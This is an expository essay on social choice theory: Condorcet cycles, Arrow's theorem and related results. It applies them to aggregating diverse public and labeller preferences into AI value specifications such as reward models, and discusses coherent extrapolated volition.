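# Condorcet cycles, Arrow's theorem and the aggregation of public preferences into AI values

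## How majorities can contradict themselves, and what Arrow proved

Social choice theory studies procedures for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. The Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began it in the late eighteenth century with mathematical work on voting, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Its older applications are in elections and welfare economics. It has recently also drawn people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, because developers tune language models on the judgments of many people who disagree with one another. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way of combining these judgments as an opaque or flawed form of preference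 aggregation, and argue that developers should use methods from social choice.

The term *value specification* means whatever sets an AI system's priorities: a written constitution, a utility function, a policy, or a reward model, a learned function that gives each possible response a single number to guide training. A developer who wants the public or a group of stakeholders to supply the value specification needs a rule for turning many people's rankings into one set of priorities. The most familiar rule is majority vote. Condorcet found in 1785 that majorities can contradict one another even when each voter's ranking is consistent, and Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some form of this problem.

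### Three majorities in a circle

Suppose a developer asks the public what an assistant should put first when values clash, and offers three options. Autonomy means doing what the user has decided, Benefit means doing what will serve the user best, and Candour means telling the user the truth, welcome or not. If a patient who has decided to stop a treatment asks for help with a letter to the clinic, then under Autonomy the assistant would write the letter, under Benefit it would try to persuade the patient to continue, and under Candour it would plainly explain the likely consequences.

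The public falls into three groups of equal size:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Autonomy | Benefit | Candour |
| Group 2 | Benefit | Candour | Autonomy |
| Group 3 | Candour | Autonomy | Benefit |

The developer now holds a vote on each pair:

| Vote | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy over Benefit | Groups 1 and 3 | Group 2 | Autonomy wins, two to one |
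| Benefit over Candour | Groups 1 and 2 | Group 3 | Benefit wins, two to one |
| Candour over Autonomy | Groups 2 and 3 | Group 1 | Candour wins, two to one |

Each group's own ranking is *transitive*. Group 1, for example, puts Autonomy above Benefit and Benefit above Candour, so it also puts Autonomy above Candour. The *majority relation*, the list of which option beats which in head-to-head majority votes, is not transitive. It forms a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle* or the voters' paradox. No option is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning one that beats every other option head to head, because each of the three loses one vote by a wide margin. A different coalition carried each vote, and although each coalition is coherent on its own pair, the three results need not fit together into one ranking.

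A cycle does harm because it makes the result depend on the order of the votes. Suppose the developer holds two rounds, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second. If Autonomy faces Benefit first, Autonomy wins and then loses to Candour. If Benefit faces Candour first, Benefit wins and then loses to Autonomy. If Candour faces Autonomy first, Candour wins and then loses to Benefit. The option that sits out the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the assistant's priority without changing any ballots.

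This agenda dependence is one of the better reasons for wanting a transitive collective ranking. Arrow at first defended transitivity as a mark of rational choice, and the economist James Buchanan objected that he had transferred a property of individuals to groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow gave a different reason in the second edition of his book, which was that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. Charles Plott defined this idea precisely in 1973: if the options are divided into smaller sets, and a choice is made from each set and then among the survivors, the procedure is path independent when the result does not vary with the initial division. Majority voting in the three-group example is not path independent. The problem can be much worse when options vary along several dimensions.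 Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that a suitable chain of majority votes can then, in most cases, lead from any starting policy to any other.

### Arrow's conditions

After Condorcet, writers on voting mostly took particular procedures and examined their properties. Arrow went the other way. He listed properties that one might reasonably want and asked which procedures have all of them. A procedure, in his sense, takes a *profile*, meaning one ranking from each voter with ties allowed, and returns a collective relation among the same options. In the form that has become standard, the conditions are these:

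- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure gives a result for every possible profile of individual rankings.
- **Collective ordering.** The result is always complete (it compares every pair of options) and transitive. Ties may occur; cycles may not.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives**, or independence for short. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
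- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference whatever the others think.

Arrow's theorem states that no procedure satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one. An *Arrow-type failure* occurs when an aggregation method unavoidably violates one of these conditions for some set of rankings. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except collective ordering.

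Independence is the condition that people most often misread. The Borda count, which violates it, gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it by each voter. With one voter in each group, Autonomy gets 2 points from group 1, none from group 2 and 1 from group 3, for a total of 3. Benefit and Candour also get 3 points each, so the result is a three-way tie, which is a complete and transitive ranking. If group 2 then moves Candour from second place to last, its ranking becomes Benefit, Autonomy, Candour. No group has changed its mind about Autonomy against Benefit, yet Autonomy now beats Benefit by 4 points to 3. This breaches independence because a change in how group 2 ranks Candour has changed the collective ranking of the other two options.

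### Why the theorem holds

The proof shows that any procedure meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator. It concerns groups of voters who can carry a decision against everyone else. A group is *decisive* for Autonomy over Benefit if the collective ranking puts Autonomy above Benefit whenever everyone in the group does and everyone outside it ranks them the other way. Under independence, voters' opinions of Candour do not affect whether the group is decisive.

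The first step is to rule out ties, which look like the natural answer to the three-group example. Suppose the procedure declares Autonomy and Benefit tied when the members of some group prefer Autonomy and everybody else prefers Benefit. If the members rank Autonomy, Benefit, Candour and the others rank Benefit, Candour, Autonomy, everybody prefers Benefit to Candour, so the collective ranking must too. Since Autonomy is tied with Benefit, it must also rank above Candour. If the members instead rank Autonomy, Candour, Benefit and the others rank Candour, Benefit, Autonomy, everybody prefers Candour to Benefit, so Candour must rank above both Benefit and Autonomy. But the same people prefer Autonomy to Candour in both cases, so independence requires the same collective ranking of that pair. A tie is therefore impossible when every voter has a strict preference, and one side must win.

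A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs. Suppose a group is decisive for Autonomy over Benefit. Its members rank Autonomy first, Benefit second and Candour third, while everybody else ranks Benefit first, Candour second and Autonomy third. The collective ranking puts Autonomy above Benefit because the group is decisive for that pair, and Benefit above Candour because everybody agrees. By transitivity, it must also put Autonomy above Candour, although everybody outside the group prefers Candour. So the group is decisive for Autonomy over Candour too, and repeating this kind of argument shows that it is decisive for every pair.

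The whole electorate is decisive, by unanimity. Since the number of voters is finite, some decisive group contains no smaller decisive group. Suppose this group has two or more members, so that we can split it into two parts. Suppose also that people hold the rankings from the three-group example, with the first part ranking Autonomy, Benefit, Candour; the second part Candour, Autonomy, Benefit; and everybody outside the group Benefit, Candour, Autonomy. Autonomy stands above Benefit, because both parts prefer it and together they are decisive. Only the second part prefers Candour to Benefit, and it is too small to be decisive, so Benefit stands above Candour. Only the first part prefers Autonomy to Candour, and it is also too small, so Candour stands above Autonomy. The collective ranking is then a cycle, which the second condition forbids, so the group must consist of one person.

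That person is a dictator. Suppose she ranks Autonomy first, Candour second and Benefit third, while everybody else puts Candour first and orders the other two however they please. The collective ranking puts Autonomy above Candour because she is decisive, and Candour above Benefit because everybody agrees. It must therefore put Autonomy above Benefit, however the others rank those two. The same reasoning works for any two options.

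Condorcet's example is thus central to the general proof. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) restates Arrow's theorem as the claim that any procedure that accepts all profiles, respects unanimity and independence, and has no dictator will produce a cycle for at least one profile. Majority voting is the best-known procedure of this type. The paper also proves the stronger result that, for some profile, the cycle includes every option. If a cycle included only three of ten priorities, a fourth might still beat all the others and a developer could adopt it, but a cycle through all ten leaves no way to rank any of them. Both results show only that a bad profile exists, and how often real electorates produce one is a separate, empirical question.

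### Which condition to give up

Weakening the demand for a transitive ranking helps very little. Plott's path independence requires only strict collective preferences to be transitive, not ties, and this weaker demand is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. But Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every compatible procedure has a set of oligarchs who jointly impose any preference they all share and who can each veto any strict preference that goes against their own. If the oligarchs are the entire public, one person who prefers Autonomy to Candour can prevent Candour from being ranked above Autonomy. Restricting the combinations of individual preferences that the procedure must handle is more promising where opinion has some structure, for instance where all voters see the options as lying along a single line (single-peaked preferences), but a developer who consults a diverse public cannot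 assume this in advance.

Few people object to unanimity or the ban on dictators, at least as rules for voting, which leaves independence. Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson of the literature is that anyone who wants to aggregate rankings without dictators, oligarchs or vetoes must weaken independence. Scholars disagree about whether this is a real loss. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" misleads. It seems right that the public's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush in the 2000 American presidential election should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but independence also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Iain McLean, however, holds that procedures that breach independence invite gross manipulation, since voters can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Both seem to be right.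 Where a voter ranks Candour does carry some information about how she regards Autonomy and Benefit, and a voter who knows that the procedure uses this information has a reason to falsify it.

Once independence goes, many procedures become available, and they disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters that contains a majority cycle. Let their letters A, B and C stand for the three priorities:

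| Ranking | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| Autonomy, Benefit, Candour | 4 |
| Autonomy, Candour, Benefit | 4 |
| Benefit, Candour, Autonomy | 9 |
| Candour, Autonomy, Benefit | 4 |
| Candour, Benefit, Autonomy | 2 |

Autonomy beats Benefit by 12 votes to 11, Benefit beats Candour by 13 to 10, and Candour beats Autonomy by 15 to 8. Three respectable voting procedures give three different priorities for the assistant from these same ballots. Candour wins under the Borda count, with 25 points against 24 for Benefit and 20 for Autonomy. Autonomy wins under instant runoff, which eliminates Candour for having the fewest first places, 6, and leaves Autonomy to beat Benefit by one vote. Benefit wins under ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 12 to 11 for Autonomy over Benefit.

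### A ranking, a single choice or a lottery

Arrow's theorem is about procedures that return a ranking, so how directly it applies to a value specification depends on what the specification has to contain.

Some specifications, most clearly reward models, need a full ranking or a score. Numerical scores are always transitive, so if Autonomy scores more than Benefit and Benefit more than Candour, Candour cannot score more than Autonomy. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard training methods compress people's preferences into a single scale, on the assumption that some shared human judgment lies underneath. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) makes the same point in terms of voting theory: when annotators disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences. It also assumes that the final ranking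 should agree with unanimous and with majority preferences. In the three-group example no ranking can agree with all three majorities, but a reward model will still produce scores. Because those scores always satisfy collective ordering, any reward model that starts from people's rankings and accepts every profile must violate one of Arrow's other conditions.

Other specifications need only one chosen option. A constitution may, for example, put Candour first without ranking the other two. Arrow's theorem does not apply directly here, because a procedure that names a winner need not rank the losers, and one cannot in general recover a ranking from it. Related theorems cover most of what Arrow's leaves out. Conitzer and colleagues point to a result like Arrow's for procedures that return a single winner or a set of acceptable options. The best-known related result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite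 theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. It concerns procedures that accept every profile, always name exactly one winner and can select at least three different options. Every such procedure either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking.

The two-round vote described earlier shows how a voter can gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose each group has one voter, and Autonomy meets Benefit in the first round. If everybody votes sincerely, Candour wins in the end, which is the worst result for voter 1. If she votes in the first round for Benefit instead of Autonomy, her favourite, Benefit wins that round with her vote and voter 2's. Benefit then beats Candour, so she gets her second choice instead of her third.

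A third kind of specification is a probability distribution over options. Language models already produce their responses partly at random, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may even be a reason not to give the same answer to a controversial question every time. In the three-group example, an obvious distribution gives each priority a one-third chance. This distribution does not rank any option as collectively better than another, so cycles are not a problem for it and Arrow's condition of collective ordering does not apply.

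Some procedure must still generate the lottery, and related results restrict which procedures can be used. One candidate is a *random dictatorship*, which draws a voter by lot and follows that voter's preference. Despite its name, it has no dictator in Arrow's sense, because nobody holds the power in advance. Nobody gains by lying either, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats random dictatorships as a key example of alignment procedures that give people no incentive to misreport. It also proves that a single setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the expected impact of such a lottery. The paper also points out a difficulty for all three kinds of specification. Developers actually choose among settings of a model's very many parameters, so short lists such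 as Autonomy, Benefit and Candour are a simplification.

### Riker's reading and Sen's

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people have drawn very different conclusions from it. In 1982 the American political scientist William Riker took the theorem as mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. On this reading, "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea because the votes alone do not determine what it is. The 23-voter profile shows why this view is appealing. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs give three different results from the same ballots, so each method seems to create a public will rather than discover one. If a company relied on such ballots to claim that its assistant followed the public's values, the claim would in effect reflect the company's choice of voting method.

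Riker's conclusion is stronger than the theorem, however. Arrow proved that every procedure goes wrong for some profile, which doesn't make the result meaningless for the profile people actually hold. If nine voters in ten put Candour first, all three of those procedures select Candour, and it would be odd to call this an artefact of the counting. Riker's reading is most plausible when majorities cycle or the leading options are very close, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens. It also relies on independence as a test of whether a collective preference is genuine, and Mackie's objection applies there too.

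In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argues that Arrow's impossibility result comes from trying to judge a society's welfare with too little information. Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians had judged policies by comparing one person's gain with another's loss. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that such comparisons have no scientific basis because nobody can look into another person's mind. That left only each person's ranking of the options, which carries about as much information as a ballot paper.

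In the three-group example, suppose that group 2 cares intensely about putting Benefit above Autonomy while groups 1 and 3 hardly mind, or suppose instead that groups 1 and 3 care intensely about the order while group 2 hardly minds. The rankings are identical in the two cases, so any procedure in Arrow's framework must return the same result for both. Asking people how strong their preferences are does not by itself solve the problem. Sen proved that the impossibility remains if each person's strengths lie on a private scale, and disappears only when strengths can also be compared between people, for instance by weighing group 2's loss against group 1's gain. Methods that add up cardinal preferences (preferences that carry strengths as well as an order) therefore need a defensible common scale.

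A more modest way to get more information than rankings provide is to let voters grade options, say as excellent, acceptable or poor, without measuring anything. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that procedures based on the median grade can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his framework had left this possibility out. These procedures avoid the impossibility only if voters mean roughly the same thing by the grades. Michael Morreau showed that if voters' thresholds for "acceptable" can differ without limit, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility holds.

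Riker's reading suits elections better, and Sen's suits the judgments of a planner who wants to know which policy would be best for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that relying only on rankings is easier to defend in a voting method than in a method for evaluating social welfare, because an election can seldom collect more. People who supply feedback for AI systems are closer to voters in this respect. According to Halpern and Micha, an annotator typically sees two responses to a prompt and selects the better one. A single selection does not record how much better that response seemed, or how the difference compares with what another annotator felt about the same pair.

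## How often majority cycles occur

The three-group example was designed to contain a cycle. To find out how often cycles arise without such design, theorists have studied random rankings, and other researchers have looked for cycles in real ballots. The two approaches give very different answers.

### When every ranking is equally likely

In the traditional model, known as *impartial culture*, each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. There are six ways to rank three options, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles.

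In one of the two possible cycles, Autonomy beats Benefit, Benefit beats Candour and Candour beats Autonomy. Each result needs at least two of the three votes, so the cycle needs at least six supporting votes. A voter can support at most two of the three results, because supporting all three would make her own preferences circular. Three voters can therefore supply at most six votes, and the cycle occurs only if every voter supports exactly two results and every result gets exactly two votes. Only the three rankings in the three-group example support two of the results, and each opposes a different one. The voters must therefore hold one each, which they can do in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The opposite cycle can also occur in 6 ways, so 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

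With more voters the figure rises towards a limit of about 8.8%, which Georges Guilbaud first calculated in 1952. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, explains why it is so low. Three head-to-head votes can turn out in eight ways, of which six form a ranking and two form a cycle, so if the votes were independent a cycle would have a chance of one in four. But a voter who prefers Autonomy to Benefit has probably placed Autonomy high, and so probably prefers it to Candour too. Autonomy comes first or last, and so on the same side of both rivals, in two-thirds of all rankings. This gives the two votes a correlation of 1/3, and in a large electorate the chance of a cycle is then

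(3/2π) × arccos(1/3) − 1/2 ≈ 0.088.

More options make the problem worse, since each one is another rival that might defeat a would-be Condorcet winner. Harrison-Trainor collects the probabilities that such a winner exists, from which these chances of having none follow:

| Options | Three voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

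With ten options and very many voters, the chance is 49%.

These figures are for a public that leans neither way on any question. Among a million such voters, the average winning margin on a pair would be only about 800 votes, so the cycles consist of near-ties. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, objects that impartial culture maximises the probability of cycles, and that after even the slightest departure from it, cycles become rarer as the electorate grows. If 51% of people prefer Autonomy to Benefit, a million voters will produce a margin of about 20,000, which is too large for chance to overturn. However, this objection holds only if the public's leanings do not form a cycle. If voters were drawn at random from the three groups, a larger electorate would make a cycle more likely.

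### Few people and many responses

Elections usually have many voters and few candidates. Feedback on language models can easily have the opposite shape, because a model can produce any number of responses to a prompt and only a few labellers, the people paid to compare them, may judge each one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study this case. They suppose that each labeller has a complete and consistent ranking of *n* responses, drawn under impartial culture. With three or more labellers, they prove, the probability of at least one majority cycle is no lower than

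1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether thus shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

A rough calculation for three labellers shows why. If n responses are split into separate sets of three, the rankings within each set are independent of those in the other sets under impartial culture, and each set has the 1-in-18 chance of a cycle derived above. The chance that no set contains a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(n/3), which is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of avoiding cycles is even lower, because cycles can also occur among three responses that are not all in the same set.

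Liu and colleagues call impartial culture a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and they prove a second version of their result without it. This version uses the *Luce model*, which gives each response a weight. A labeller picks her first choice with probability proportional to the weights, picks her second the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the chance of a cycle still approaches one exponentially, though the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of labellers.

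The theorem is a good guide to what a developer may find in the judgments of a small panel, but it gives no reason to think that the public's own preferences are cyclic. In the Luce model, the probability that a labeller ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. In the population as a whole, a majority therefore always prefers the response with the larger weight, so the majority relation follows the weights and has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from the small number of labellers. If the weights are all different and the list of responses stays fixed, these cycles will disappear as more labellers join.

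A cycle somewhere on a long list also need not prevent a clear choice. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first three form a cycle, but the fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so it is a Condorcet winner. A developer who needs a single response can take the fourth and ignore the cycle. One who needs a score for every response cannot, since scores are always transitive. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists does also fall to zero as responses are added, but much more slowly. With three labellers it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so that four times as many responses only halve it. (The same paper uses this second result to study training methods that aim at a mixture of responses.)

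### Elections and polls

The older evidence is mostly individual cases. Riker argued in 1958 that amendments to an agricultural spending bill had produced a cycle in the US House of Representatives in 1953, and later writers reported others in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Mackie reviewed legislative cases in a 2003 book and argued that nobody has demonstrated a cycle in an actual legislature. Even if some of these cases are sound, they are little help in estimating how often cycles occur, because scholars write about votes that look like cycles and pass over the thousands that do not. Estimating a rate requires complete ballots from every election in some large set.

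Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, supply such counts in the course of testing a new voting method:

| Ballots | Number | Average options | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections, 2012, 2017 and 2022 | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
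| Polls on a free internet voting service | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | about 5,900 (26%) |

The averages for the internet polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. Of the 1,936 political elections, 16 (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, about 25% of elections with five candidates and 37% with seven would have none.

Mackie had expected something like this. He replied to Riker that cycles among mass electorates are "absent or trivial", citing measurements of citizens' preferences in his own book and in work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues. He argues that people's rankings are correlated even in a diverse society because they live in the same world and share many basic concerns. By "trivial" he means that any remaining cycles should be among options close to the centre of opinion, where it matters little which one wins. He also answers McKelvey and Schofield's theorem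 about chains of majority votes by saying that outcomes stay near the centre if opinion clusters around it and people vote strategically.

In both American exceptions, the cycle depended on one very close head-to-head result. In 2021 about 10,000 people voted for a council member in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight people had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Although these cycles are far weaker than the two-to-one cycle in the three-group example, they still affected who could claim to have won. Worlobah took the Minneapolis seat under instant runoff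 and would also have won under ranked pairs, but the method that Todd and Volić propose selects Arab.

The internet polls are harder to interpret because a typical one has only 33 ballots, so two options can easily tie, and a tie can leave a poll with no Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a broad collection of rankings that includes the Tour de France and lists of cities as well as votes. In 86% of them, one option beats every other. In another 8%, some option is unbeaten but ties with at least one rival, which leaves about 6% with no unbeaten option. That share varies widely by subject and reaches about 35% for the city rankings, of which only 37% have an outright winner and another 28% have an unbeaten option that ties.

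A consultation on AI values might resemble either kind of data. If a developer asks a large national sample to choose among five broad priorities, the political elections are the closer comparison, and a cycle would be surprising. If thirty stakeholders rank a long list of draft principles, the internet polls are closer. Even the comparison with elections is shaky, because parties select the candidates in most elections and voters can usually place them somewhere between left and right. Autonomy, Benefit and Candour may not fit on any similar scale, although discussion before the vote might help people find one.

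Some questions are also more prone to cycles than others. Mackie notes that when people vote purely on how to divide a fixed sum, theory predicts no small central region where outcomes should settle. If three groups divide a dollar by majority vote, two of them can always agree on a new division that takes money from the third. A vote on whose interests an assistant should favour could have this structure, even among people who agree about honesty and harm. Mackie adds that some legislatures reach stable divisions by giving everyone a share, possibly because members care about fairness.

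### What is known about labellers

Researchers writing about language models often state that human preferences are cyclic. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that human preferences "often exhibit intransitive, cyclic patterns", and cite work such as Amos Tversky's 1969 study of individual choice and William Gehrlein's 2006 book on Condorcet's paradox. Neither of these works is about people judging the output of AI systems. Liu and colleagues also cite a cycle that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001, before such systems existed. There appears to be no published count of how often majority preferences form cycles, either among labellers comparing AI responses or among members of the public comparing statements of value.

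Huang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They build a preference model with two parts, one that gives each response a score and one that can represent cycles. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well such models pick the better response, it does slightly better than a model with scores alone, with a gain of 1.23% for one small base model. This is weak evidence about cycles in people's preferences, because the combined model is more flexible in general and they link the improvement to test items where several answers are about equally good. Their experiments on mixtures of rankings and cycles use artificial data with cycles built in.

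The usual way of collecting feedback makes a direct count difficult. To observe a majority cycle, a researcher needs at least three responses to the same prompt, a comparison of every pair, and enough people judging each pair to establish what the majority thinks. A labeller who sees one pair and moves on contributes very little to this. If different people judge the three pairs, an apparent cycle may have any of three causes:

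- **Disagreement.** Everyone has a consistent ranking, but the rankings combine as in the three-group example. Only this is a Condorcet cycle.
- **Noise.** Labellers find the responses about equally good, or answer carelessly, and the results would change if they judged the pairs again.
- **Individual inconsistency.** One person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and does so reliably, perhaps because each pair draws her attention to a different quality.

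Noise alone can produce many apparent cycles. If labellers choose at random and independently on each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible results are circular, so a quarter of all triples will look like cycles. That is almost three times the rate under impartial culture, where each voter's ranking must be consistent. A dataset in which 10% or 20% of triples are circular might therefore contain no Condorcet cycles at all. To tell the causes apart, the same people would have to judge all three pairs more than once.

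A developer can remove a cycle that comes from noise by collecting more judgments, but more judgments will only confirm a cycle that comes from disagreement. Arrow's framework doesn't cover a person whose preferences are inconsistent, because she has no ranking to submit.

### Circular choices by a single model

Language models' choices can also be circular, and models are easier to test than people because an experimenter can ask the same question many times. Models increasingly stand in for people as judges of other models' responses and as simulated survey respondents. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examine whether circular choices are just noise around a single ranking. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair from lists of 50 items. Two tasks were factual (which city has more people, which isotope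 has the longer half-life), one was a matter of taste (which joke is funnier), and one used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice.

Chawla and colleagues tested for a property that any single ranking with independent noise must have. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If one ranking lies behind these choices, the model must pick A over C at least 70% of the time, since A and C are further apart in that ranking than either of the other pairs. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models fell short of this standard by significantly more than chance would produce under a single ranking. The shortfall persisted when the wording of the prompt and the order of the items were held fixed. A model can fail this test without having a cycle. If it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the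 time but A over C only 80% of the time, it fails, but its majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third. Some failures were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

The proposed explanation is that cycles can arise within a single AI model as they do among Condorcet's voters. Each answer may draw on one of several internally consistent rankings, and pooling the answers may then produce a cycle. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five such rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as one with a single ranking. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

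A mixture of rankings cannot be the only reason that models fail the test. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, yet those choices failed the test by more than chance allows. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a mixture from noise that affects several items at once, and that they have no independent check on the rankings they infer. A mixture also does not always indicate several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use different rankings for the populations of American cities, with Denver third in two of them and forty-first in the most common one. Denver is nineteenth, and the differences are presumably just factual errors.

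The same method, applied to human answers from the Moral Machine, attributes 59% of comparisons to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects law-abiding people of high status, and 15% to a third. Because these are shares of comparisons, not people, it is unclear whether three groups disagreed or individuals switched between outlooks. The shares still suggest that this kind of disagreement need not lead to a cycle. If 59% of voters held one strict ranking, the option it places higher would win every head-to-head vote, so no cycle could occur however the other 41% voted.

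## Adding up strength of preference: coherent extrapolated volition

Majority voting counts a faint preference as much as a strong one. If each preference had a numerical strength, a developer could add up the strengths and rank the options by their totals, which can't produce a cycle. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proposal for giving an AI the values of all humanity. It appeals to strength of preference but never specifies how to add the strengths up.

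### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should aim at. He did not want its programmers to impose their own moral principles on everybody else. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is to take box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person she wishes to be, and had grown up further together with other people. The AI would do this for all living humans, using models of their minds, and act where the results agree. Its first task would be to work out what process people would want in its place, so the programmers' design is only a starting point.

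Extrapolation would remove some disagreements, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent cycles. Suppose group 1 in the three-group example puts Autonomy above Benefit only because its members wrongly believe that the assistant is a poor judge of what is good for them. If they knew better, they would rank Benefit first, Autonomy second and Candour third, and Benefit would beat both its rivals by two to one. But new information can also create a cycle. If group 1 had started with that second ranking because it trusted the assistant too much, learning the truth would move Autonomy back above Benefit and produce the cycle in the three-group example.

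Where people still disagree, Yudkowsky proposes measuring *coherence*, which rises as more people agree and hold their wishes more strongly, and falls as others oppose them. He says a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, unlike in a simple majority vote. He wants the AI to need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants it to stop safely instead of guessing. He gives no formula for any of this.

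If all three groups hold their views firmly, a third of humanity strongly opposes each majority, so the AI probably does not act on the question. In Arrow's terms, this gives up completeness, one of the two requirements of a collective ordering. The drawback is that inaction preserves the status quo, so a determined minority can block change, much like the oligarchs in Gibbard's theorem. When a patient asks an assistant for a letter, the assistant cannot stay neutral by not acting, because declining to write it is also an answer.

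Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules two days after writing them. He noted that requiring broad agreement could make the programmers' first design too hard to correct, and that a strong enough win might have to allow rewriting the whole process. He accepted that 80% of extrapolated humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, arguing that the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. At most, he suggested a "Last Judge" who could inspect the outcome and switch the AI off.

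### Totals and scales

Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), discussed how to combine people's preferences in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky had founded. He imagined that extrapolation had made everybody's beliefs converge but not their preferences. Arrow's theorem then threatens coherent extrapolated volition if the preferences are only rankings, but Muehlhauser thought they also had strengths. Economists since Vilfredo Pareto had complained that strength of preference has no natural unit, and he believed that neuroscience had found one in the firing rate of nerve cells.

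Adding strengths does remove the cycle. Suppose the three groups have these utilities, numbers that express how much they value each option:

| | Autonomy | Benefit | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| Total if group 3's numbers are tripled | 13 | 19 | 31 |

Benefit wins with 19, although groups 1 and 3 both prefer Autonomy to it. Each of them prefers Autonomy by only one point, while group 2 prefers Benefit by ten. If the numbers measure strength of preference on a common scale, it is reasonable to overrule the majority. Of Arrow's conditions, adding scores violates independence. If group 1 valued Benefit at 0.5 instead of 9, all three groups would still rank the options the same way, but Benefit's total would fall to 10.5 and Autonomy would move ahead.

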